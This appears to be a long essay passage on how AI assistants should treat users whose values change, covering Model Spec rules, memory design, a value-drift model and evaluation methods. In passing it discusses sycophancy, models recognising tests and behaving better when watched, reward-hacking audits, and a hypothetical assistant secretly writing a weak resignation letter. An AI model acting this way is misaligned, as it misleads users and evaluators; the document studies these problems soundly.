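That example is a small case of the same problem, because a user's stated wish to learn is an earlier preference that can count against what would be easiest for her today. She may have stated it this morning or three years ago, and she may have changed careers since. The passage gives no rule for when such a wish expires. One could extend the test from reliance to gifts and baptisms, but the two Daniels would endorse different things.

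### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec has more explicit rules. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. When two instructions from the same source conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant, while considering how much time has passed.

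OpenAI lets the model object but leaves the final decision to the user. When the model can take actions and the user's goals or values are unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. OpenAI's firmest rules on wellbeing forbid the model from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania, or from undermining the user's relationships with other people.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those revisions describe guidance about teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and the limits of a model's abilities, along with smaller edits. They don't mention adults whose values have changed.

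The rule that later instructions replace earlier ones seems to favour current preferences, and for most requests it should. If Ruth told the assistant last year to write to her in a formal style and now asks for a friendlier one, it can switch without a theory of personal identity. But Daniel meant his old instruction for a future occasion, so a request for help with baptism could activate it rather than cancel it. Alice likewise told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that always followed the latest message could not keep any Ulysses contract, including the fourteen-day delay that Ana might have set before her retreat, but one that always followed standing instructions would have to refuse Alice unhealthy food permanently.

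OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers the model but not product features such as memory. Yet Daniel's instruction reaches the model only through such a feature. Under the October 2025 text, the output of a software tool has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction inside it as information. A message from the company itself outranks anything the user writes. The model may therefore treat Daniel's instruction as only a fact about him if the product retrieves it with a search tool, but might give it more authority than anything he says today if the product pastes it into the company's own message.

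A sensible fix would be to label every saved instruction as the user's own words, with the date and the condition he attached. The model could then correctly treat it as an earlier message from Daniel.

OpenAI requires a time limit whenever a user authorises a model to carry out a task with some independence. When the limit expires, the model stops until the user confirms a new one. This rule would also suit Ulysses contracts, in which users give instructions that bind them later. For example, the assistant could have asked Ruth after a year whether she still wanted it to hold her to her retirement plan, which would have given her a chance to revise the plan before her husband died.

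### Turning a principle into training examples

A written principle changes a model's behaviour only through training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to produce synthetic training data and to rank possible responses. The examples in OpenAI's Model Spec usually pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one, often for a request near a difficult boundary.

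Here is how a company might do this for Daniel, in outline:

1. **State the principle.** When a competent adult's request conflicts with an instruction he saved earlier, the assistant tells him about the instruction, asks once whether he still wants it, and follows his answer.
2. **Write the situation.** A man has been a Christian for eight months and wants help choosing readings for his baptism. The memory contains his instruction, dated three years ago, to argue against conversion.
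3. **Collect several replies.** One helps with the readings and asks about the instruction. Another congratulates him warmly and never mentions it. A third presents six arguments against the resurrection before it will discuss readings.
4. **Rank them by the principle.** The reply that helps and asks comes first. The congratulation hides something he may want to know, and the arguments ignore what he asked for.
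5. **Train the model** to make replies like the preferred one more likely.

Daniel might well give the warm congratulation the highest rating if asked on the spot. Training on the principle and training on immediate ratings would then push the model in opposite directions, and the result would depend on how much of each the company used.

A model could also learn the wrong lesson from one example. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. If every example concerned someone becoming a Christian, the model might learn only to be encouraging about Christianity. The company therefore needs examples of the opposite case, such as a woman who left the Church eight months ago, wants help writing to her parish, and once told the assistant to argue her back into the faith. The preferred reply should have the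 same form as in the conversion examples.

Other variations would teach the model the limits of the principle. In some examples, the user only expressed an opinion and left no instruction, and the best reply doesn't mention that opinion. Without these examples, the model might learn to quote the user's past views whenever they show a new interest. In others, the user has already told the assistant to delete the instruction, so the assistant shouldn't mention it. A few should involve an instruction that the user's husband evidently dictated.

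An AI model often does the ranking. If people's immediate reactions shaped that model too, it may favor the warm congratulation. Human reviewers should at least check the pairs where the pleasant reply and the correct one differ.

### Fast and slow memories

Even a well-trained model can use only the information its memory provides. OpenAI notes that software in ChatGPT shortens a very long conversation before the model sees it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are missing. Keeping the newest text suits most tasks, but it means that a user's earlier values are the first to be lost.

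Other systems build up a picture of the user over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a simple formula for this in a model of how personal assistants might affect a society's values:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

V is the user's actual value at a given time, and M is the assistant's estimate of it. At each update, the assistant moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V, where λ is the learning rate and lies between 0 and 1.

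Suppose the value is commitment to Christianity, and Daniel's conversion raises it from 0 to 1. If his commitment stays at 1, the assistant's estimate after t updates is 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>t</sup>. The estimate takes seven updates to get halfway to Daniel's new value when λ = 0.1, but only one when λ = 0.5.

| The assistant's estimate | Slow learner (λ = 0.1) | Fast learner (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
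| After four updates at the new value | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| After eight, if the new value lasts | 0.57 | nearly 1 |
| After eight, if the user went back to 0 after the fourth | 0.23 | 0.06 |

No single learning rate suits both Ana and Daniel. If Ana's new values last for only four updates, the fast learner has almost completely adopted them by then and might help her make a gift she will soon regret. The slow learner is more cautious with Ana, but it treats Daniel as mostly an atheist long after his conversion.

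The last row shows that the slow learner, though less affected by a passing change, also takes longer to recover from one. Four updates after Ana has returned to her old outlook, its estimate is still 0.23, while the fast learner's is 0.06. It might keep suggesting retreats for months to someone who would rather not think about them.

The effect of λ also depends on how often the slow learner updates, so a designer cannot ensure caution just by choosing a low value such as 0.1. At that value, the estimate of Daniel's commitment after eight months is 0.97 with weekly updates (about 35 in total) but only 0.57 with monthly updates.

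### The assistant's pull on the user

The user also reacts to the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues represent this with a second quantity, α, which they call "alignment strength". It measures how strongly the assistant's picture of the user draws her towards that picture. At each step, the assistant changes her value by

α × (M − V)

The name may mislead, because people usually think of strong alignment as a good thing. The idea is that if an assistant acts consistently with its picture of someone, and she trusts it and uses it a lot, it will tend to confirm that picture. Daniel's assistant could do this without arguing with him, by recommending the sceptical podcasts he used to enjoy and drafting his emails in the dry tone he used to take about religion.

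Suppose V starts at 1 and M at 0 in the two formulas, with λ and α both set to 0.1. After one step, Daniel's commitment has fallen to 0.9 and the assistant's estimate has risen to 0.1. After two steps, they are at 0.82 and 0.18. If nothing else influences him, they meet at λ / (λ + α), which here is 0.5, so the assistant has undone half of his conversion merely by updating its estimate slowly. If the assistant updated faster, with λ = 0.5 and the same α, his commitment would settle at 0.83.

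The real Daniel would also be subject to the other influences in the full model, which are random drift, the people around him and what he learns from experience. A parish that sees him every Sunday could easily influence him more than an assistant would. Nobody has measured α for any product, so the 0.1 is only an illustration. But an assistant could plausibly have some influence. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Those conversations were designed to persuade, while an assistant with an outdated memory would influence people by accident.

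In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate. This gives Daniel some protection, since he would probably stop using an assistant that kept treating him as an atheist. It protects Ana less, because if her assistant quickly adopts her new outlook, the two agree about everything and she keeps using it, even if neither has noticed that she can't pay her rent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

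Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed pull can lock people and groups into outdated values, and that the pull should adapt to circumstances. For an individual, that could mean the assistant relies less on its old picture of the user when there are signs of a major change. This suggestion is reasonable, but the model also measures how well someone is doing by how closely her values fit the society around her, which doesn't transfer well to individuals. By that standard, Daniel would lose something by becoming a Christian in a mostly secular city, whatever his faith meant to him. The researchers say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral necessity, so an assistant's designers shouldn't use the measure as a goal.

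### Keeping a history

A single running estimate can move too fast or too slowly, but its more serious fault is that it can describe a state the user was never in. An estimate of 0.34 would put Daniel about a third of the way from atheism to Christianity, where he has perhaps never been. It also doesn't record that he changed, when, or why.

A memory system can keep those facts instead. EvoMem, presented in June 2026 with a set of tests called EvoArena, keeps a history of changes and the reasons for them. For Ana, such a history might contain three entries. The first would record that in March she wanted six months' expenses saved before taking any risk with her job. The second would record that in the autumn, five days after a retreat, she asked to resign and said that security mattered less to her now. The third would be for whether the savings target still mattered, and it would stay blank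 until she answered.

With this record, the assistant can quote the March target, say how old it is and ask about it. If the newest statement had overwritten the old one, the assistant couldn't mention the target. If the software had averaged the two, the assistant might treat Ana as moderately interested in saving, which was never true of her.

Entries in the user's history should keep the user's own words where possible. If a model summarises "I'm tired of being careful" as "no longer values financial security", it records a passing complaint as a lasting change of values, and the assistant will later treat that interpretation as fact. Stated reasons need similar care, because people, including converts, sometimes revise their memories of why they changed. The history should record that the user gave a certain reason on a certain date, and leave open whether it was the real one.

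What the software retrieves matters as much as what it stores. A search for "baptism" might find Daniel's old instruction, which mentions conversion, and miss eight months of messages about choir practice and Lent. Daniel would then look to the model like a convinced atheist who had suddenly asked for baptism readings. Whenever the software retrieves an old statement, it should also look for newer ones on the same subject, even if they use different words.

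### What it costs to remember

A history of changed values is among the most intimate records a company could hold. Ana's would show that she had taken a drug that is illegal in most places, which might interest an employer, an insurer or a court. Daniel's would show that he had left one belief for another, which is dangerous in some countries or families. Ruth's would show when she was grieving and how much her house was worth, which would help a fraudster looking for recent widows with property to sell. European law gives extra protection to data about religion and health for reasons like these.

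Keeping reasons as well as changes makes the record more useful to the assistant but more harmful if it leaks. An entry such as "Stopped saving after psilocybin retreat, says career felt meaningless" reveals far more about the user than "Moved $500 to savings."

The assistant can often do its job with less personal information. To remind Ana about her target, it needs the figure, the date and a note that she has since described a change in her priorities. The note needn't mention psilocybin. To avoid treating Ruth's retirement plan as current, it needs to know that the plan assumed two people. It can ask before saving anything about religion, drugs or a death, and it can let the user read and correct what it has saved. It should also keep such details out of messages to other people. Ruth's estate agent, for example, doesn't need to know how long ago her husband died. OpenAI wants its models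 to check whether an outside service is trustworthy, and whether the user's request calls for sharing sensitive data, before they send that data.

Deleting something is harder to reconcile with keeping a history. If Daniel tells the assistant to delete his old instruction, a system that records every change might keep the text and add a note that he deleted it. The assistant would obey him in conversation, but the text would still be on a server and might turn up in a later search. Daniel would reasonably expect it to be gone. The software should erase the instruction and its history, even though the assistant then can't remind him of it if he leaves the Church.

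## How to test an assistant's behaviour

No published test appears to cover a situation like Daniel's, in which an assistant has an instruction from before a change of values and a later request that conflicts with it. Tests of assistants' memory come close, but they mostly reward recovering the user's latest preference, which assumes that the latest preference should take priority.

The closest existing test is about changing religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models about 182 possible moves between 14 religious and non-religious outlooks. The simulated user had always belonged to one and now felt drawn to another. A grader model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging the move) to 7 (strongly encouraging it).

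Every model treated some changes of belief differently from the reverse change. On average, the models were warmer about joining the Catholic Church than about leaving it, and warmer about leaving atheism than about adopting it. The odds that a model would support leaving atheism were about twice the odds that it would support leaving Catholicism. So if Daniel's church is Catholic, he would probably get more encouragement than a lifelong Catholic who had become an atheist. Israelsen and colleagues would accept a model that questions conversions or one that welcomes them, as long as it treats them all alike. The users in their study each sent a single message and had no history with the assistant, so the results can't show how a model handles an old instruction.

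*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's advice holds up when a believer pushes against it. It contains 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular, and grades replies against the tradition's own texts. When users didn't name their faith, the five models tested tended to treat vows and religious duties as open to renegotiation, which in effect favours current preferences. Adding one line about the user's faith made good first answers much more common, but the models still backed away from their advice in 17% of the conversations that had started well. The benchmark can't settle Daniel's case either, because it grades replies against the user's professed faith, and his has changed.

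### Conversations that differ in one respect

A workable test would use pairs of conversations that are identical except for one factor. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) used a similar design for mental health, giving 41 models the same clinical facts from a clinician, a caregiver or the person concerned. The models' recommendations differed depending on who was asking.

For transformative experiences, six factors seem most important:

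| Factor | One version | Other version | Should the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The user joined a church | The user left one | No |
| Cause | A psychedelic session | A bereavement | In tone and questions, but not in willingness to help |
| Time since | A year | Five days | Yes, if the step is hard to undo |
| Reversibility | Drafting a letter | Sending $40,000 | Yes |
| Earlier instruction | None | "Argue with me if I consider this" | Yes, by mentioning it |
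| Who gains | Nobody else | The centre that ran the retreat | Yes, by suggesting outside advice |

The test can therefore detect whether an assistant reacts to something irrelevant or ignores something relevant. An assistant that gave everyone the same warning would pass the first row and fail the last four.

It is hard to write a pair of test cases that differ only in whether the user is joining or leaving a church. Baptism, for example, has no exact counterpart for someone leaving, so a pair built around it would differ in other ways. It would be better for both users to ask for the same thing, such as a letter telling their parents about the change. Any earlier instructions should also mirror each other.

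Six factors with two settings each make 64 combinations, which would take 12,800 conversations at 200 for each combination. Changing one factor at a time from a common starting point takes only seven versions and 1,400 conversations, but it would miss factors that matter mainly in combination, as time and reversibility do. For example, five days should make a big difference to a $40,000 gift and hardly any to a draft. Adding one version in which both time and reversibility change would reveal this and bring the total to 1,600 conversations.

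### An invented result

Suppose researchers run 200 conversations about joining a faith and 200 about leaving one. The assistant urges caution in 62% of the first group and 38% of the second, a gap of 24 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.095

The margin of error is about 9.5 points, so the true gap probably lies between 14.5 and 33.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large, so the researchers can conclude that the assistant treats the two directions differently.

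The formula assumes 400 independent conversations. If the researchers wrote only ten stories for each direction and ran each story twenty times, one odd story could account for much of the gap, and the real margin of error could be far wider. The cause of the gap is also unclear. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a model may be responding to real differences between religions, such as how much they demand of members. Naming the same church in both halves of each pair would rule out that explanation.

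Equal treatment is necessary because Daniel asked for help with a letter, and the assistant's opinion of his new beliefs shouldn't affect how much help he gets. But it isn't sufficient, because an assistant can treat people who join a faith and people who leave one equally badly. The company could equalize treatment by making the assistant nag people who leave as often as it nags people who join. It could also make the assistant praise everybody, or tell everybody that a sudden change of belief may be a symptom.

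### What to score and what only to describe

Some standards should be acceptable to almost anyone, whichever self they think an assistant should serve. A grader could answer yes or no to each of these:

- Does the reply state the earlier instruction accurately, without making it stronger or broader?
- Does it avoid diagnosing the user?
- Does it avoid claiming to know her true self, whether by saying "this isn't you" or "you've finally become yourself"?
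- Does it help with steps she can undo?

Graders already use items like the second. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses models to check whether a reply to someone with signs of psychosis labels the person's beliefs as delusional or tries to diagnose them. The fourth item needs careful wording, because OpenAI's example about resigning has the assistant raise the user's goals before it drafts anything. A reply that asks one question first should pass, as long as the letter follows.

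Informed people disagree about other things, such as how long Ana should wait, or whether the assistant should mention an opinion she never turned into an instruction. Kadous and colleagues faced a similar problem with Protestants, who share a Bible but no single authority on how to read it. Their first set of questions mostly measured which denomination the grading guide resembled. They then had a language model answer 50 ordinary pastoral questions using the texts of each of seven Protestant traditions separately. The advice was the same on 78% of the questions, differed only in emphasis on 6%, and conflicted on 16%. After a further review, they scored 36 of the questions on which the answers matched and none of the disputed ones.

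A test of transformative experiences could use the same method, but with human judges, to find the items they agree on. A priest, someone who has left a church, a bereavement counsellor and a psychedelic therapist could each judge the same replies without seeing the others' verdicts. Human judges matter because one model family wrote and compared all seven sets of Protestant answers, so some of the agreement may have come from the model.

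The disputed items are still worth measuring, but as a profile without a total. Here is one for two invented assistants:

| How often the assistant... | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| suggests waiting before a $40,000 gift, five days after a retreat | 90% | 45% |
| suggests waiting before the same gift, a year after | 60% | 5% |
| mentions an old opinion that was never an instruction | 50% | 10% |

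Ana might well have chosen A before her retreat and B after it. Anyone who combined these rows into a single score would have to decide whether her earlier or later choice was right.

### Automated auditing

People can't write and read thousands of long conversations for every new model, so developers have partly automated the work. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays the user and invents the setting, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on every model tested, and three judge models scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per tested model.

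Models can often tell that they are in a test, and may then behave better than usual. An instruction never to convert, followed immediately by a request about baptism, would look suspicious. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47.3%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for a kind of cheating called reward hacking, their measure of how hard it is to tell transcripts from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. For Daniel's case, the old instruction should appear among dozens of saved notes about recipes and train times.

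A test can also begin with a real conversation, as *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does for AI agents. Anthropic similarly had Claude Opus 4.7 continue conversations that had gone badly, as if it had written the earlier flattery itself. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This method would suit Ana's case because it could show whether an assistant that has praised her plans for five days can still bring up the rent.

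The results also depend on how researchers set up the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditors extra material, such as a real codebase, before they tested coding agents. The codebase lowered sycophancy scores for one pairing of auditor and tested model and raised them for another. The three judges agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A report that an assistant is sycophantic in 12% of cases therefore means little unless it also describes the auditor's setup and the judge.

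Matched pairs reduce this problem if the same auditor and judges handle both halves. But an auditor that improvises may push harder in one direction than the other, which would make the halves less comparable. Testers should fix at least the user's first few messages in advance.

### Simulated users and model graders

A fixed script can't respond to what the assistant says, so longer tests need something to play the user. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated messages with what real people wrote at the same point in real conversations. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged their position and 8.2% after it agreed with them. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

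That simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant seemed correct. When the assistant agreed with a claim that a grader judged false, the simulator objected 58% of the time, although the claim was supposed to be its own. A simulated Daniel might similarly object when the assistant agrees with his theology. Three other simulators responded to disagreement more as people do, but pushed back too often overall. Huang concludes that researchers should check each simulator before relying on it.

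*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people and found the simulators excessively cooperative and more positive in their ratings. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises the common practice of giving a simulated user a goal that it can't abandon. Such a goal would ruin a test of Ana's gift, because a simulator told to donate $40,000 would keep trying to do so even after a reminder that only two months' expenses would remain. Researchers couldn't tell whether the reminder was useful.

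*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports better results. Simulators given profiles of real users produced ratings that correlated at 0.7 with human ratings. But the tasks were maths tutoring and document writing, where users generally want the same thing at the end as at the beginning.

Grader models need similar checks. Israelsen and colleagues had six people score 28 of the replies about religion, and their grader's scores agreed closely with the group's (0.90, where 1 is perfect). But the people rated replies that presented a new faith as a continuation of the old one as more encouraging than the grader did. A grader could easily misjudge a reply telling Daniel that Christianity is what he was always looking for, because it presents his new faith in this way and also claims to know his true self.

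Comparing two model graders with each other is a weaker check than comparing them with human raters, because both models could make the same mistakes about what a vow is. *FaithfulBench* used two graders whose scores were similar (a correlation of 0.83), but no human raters scored the results. For this test, people who have joined a faith and people who have left one should both score a sample.

### Tests against a developer's own principles

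Researchers can also check whether models follow their developers' published principles. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well models follow its Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 specific points in the Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. A grader model scored each reply five times, and the researchers checked its scoring guides against replies that people had labelled as compliant or not.

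Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests, and they leave longer conversations and tool use for later versions of the test. Testing Ana's transfer and Daniel's three-year-old instruction would need both.

Outside researchers have run similar tests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) turned more than 100 published statements into prompts for 16 models from six developers and found consistency gaps of up to 20%, even with each developer's own model as the judge. In the 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's principles. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that the public evidence still has significant gaps.

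Even a perfect score wouldn't settle which of Ana's values the assistant should serve. Anthropic doesn't tie flourishing to either her old or her new outlook, so one model could follow the values she held last year, another the values she holds this week, and both could comply fully. Such tests are most useful where the principles are definite. The principles forbid hidden goals, for example, so a test would catch an assistant that deliberately wrote Ana a weak resignation letter without telling her.

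### Asking real users again later

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked, and suggests following up with interviews. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study that followed up with users in a similar way. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot's answer soon after they received it. The extension asked them to rate the answer again if a related email arrived later, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel.

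Over two weeks, the researchers recorded 182 conversations and obtained both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these, and in 32 of those 40 it fell (p = 0.045). People explained in interviews that they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed.

The result is suggestive at best. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, the 71 pairs came from eight people, and 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework. A drop in trust after two days also doesn't mean that anyone's values changed. The study does show that people will answer the same question twice about a real conversation, and that some change their answer when they learn more.

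A study of people like Ana would have to last at least six months. It is a good idea to question her after events such as her first month without a salary, because she will have learned more by then than by an arbitrary date. But researchers should also question her at fixed times. If they asked only when bills were overdue, they would mostly hear from her on bad days.

### When the assistant helped form the person who approves

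If Ana's assistant has spent a year telling her how brave she was, her approval of the assistant is weak evidence that it behaved well, like the contentment of Paul's lobotomy patients. Asking her again later won't help, because the assistant will have had longer to influence her.

A record from before the assistant's first reply would help a little. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) asked people how likely they were to make a decision, such as quitting a job, before and after a chatbot told their fortune. Comparing the two answers shows whether the conversation influenced them, but many other things would also affect Ana over a year.

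Researchers therefore need a comparison group. They could randomly give some volunteers an assistant that discusses the retreat with them and others one that sticks to practical tasks. If 85% of the first group and 65% of the second approved of their decisions a year later, and the groups were large enough, random assignment would make the conversations about the retreat the likely cause of the difference. The result wouldn't show whether those conversations helped people understand their decisions or only made them comfortable with them.

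A second comparison could partly answer that question. People who went on a retreat at least a year ago, and never discussed it with an AI system, could read the conversations and rate the replies. The assistant under test won't have influenced these raters, though friends and retreat staff will have. If Ana's group loves a reply that the raters find manipulative, the researchers have good reason to distrust the group's approval.

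The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* suggests another standard. It describes a test called DeliberationBench, which compares how AI systems shift people's opinions with how deliberative polls do. In these polls, members of the public discuss an issue after balanced briefings. For Ana, the equivalent would be a few conversations with a trained listener who has no stake in her choice. A difference between the two groups wouldn't prove that the assistant was at fault, but it would show what to investigate. The Cosmos Institute similarly treats a poor match with the polls as a cause for concern, but doesn't want developers to train models to match them perfectly.

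The questionnaires can also affect people. One participant in Gebreegziabher's study said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how often chatbots agreed with her. Adding a group that answers only at the end would show how much of any change comes from answering the earlier questionnaires.

### Consent and safety

Researchers can run most of the matched-conversation test with invented users instead of vulnerable people. The follow-up studies must involve vulnerable people, which limits what researchers may do.

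Researchers shouldn't give anyone a drug to test an assistant. They can recruit people who have already booked a retreat, as Timmermann's and Nayak's teams recruited people who already planned to take psychedelics. Participants can then consent and describe their values before the experience. Someone still under the influence can't give valid consent, so researchers should wait until the drug has worn off and then confirm that the participant still wants to take part.

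*How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025) advises careful preparation, an experienced person to oversee any episode of anxiety, and help afterwards with making sense of the session. A study that only involves asking participants questions can have fewer safeguards, but it needs a clinician on call and a rule for pausing when, for example, a participant reports several nights without sleep.

Researchers should not give any group an assistant they expect to do harm. It would be wrong, for example, to randomly assign Ana an assistant that flatters her to see whether she gives away her savings. Researchers can compare replies that informed people already consider acceptable, such as one that suggests waiting two months and one that mentions the savings without further comment. They should test flattery and hidden resistance only with simulated users.

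Bereaved people can rarely agree to a study before the death, so researchers could recruit them afterwards through a bereavement service, give them a week to decide, and let them withdraw and delete their answers without explanation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked participants for permission to share their browsing records one event at a time, once they could see what the request covered, and three of the eight wanted even finer control. Asking each time would suit a widow whose records include her husband's medical bills.

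The email trigger would be a bad choice for Ruth, though, because a message from the undertaker could bring up a questionnaire about her chatbot. Letting her choose the dates would be kinder. Some researchers may prefer to exclude everyone in the first three months of grief. This would protect people when they are most distressed, but nobody would then study the decisions that widows make in those months, some of them with an assistant's help.
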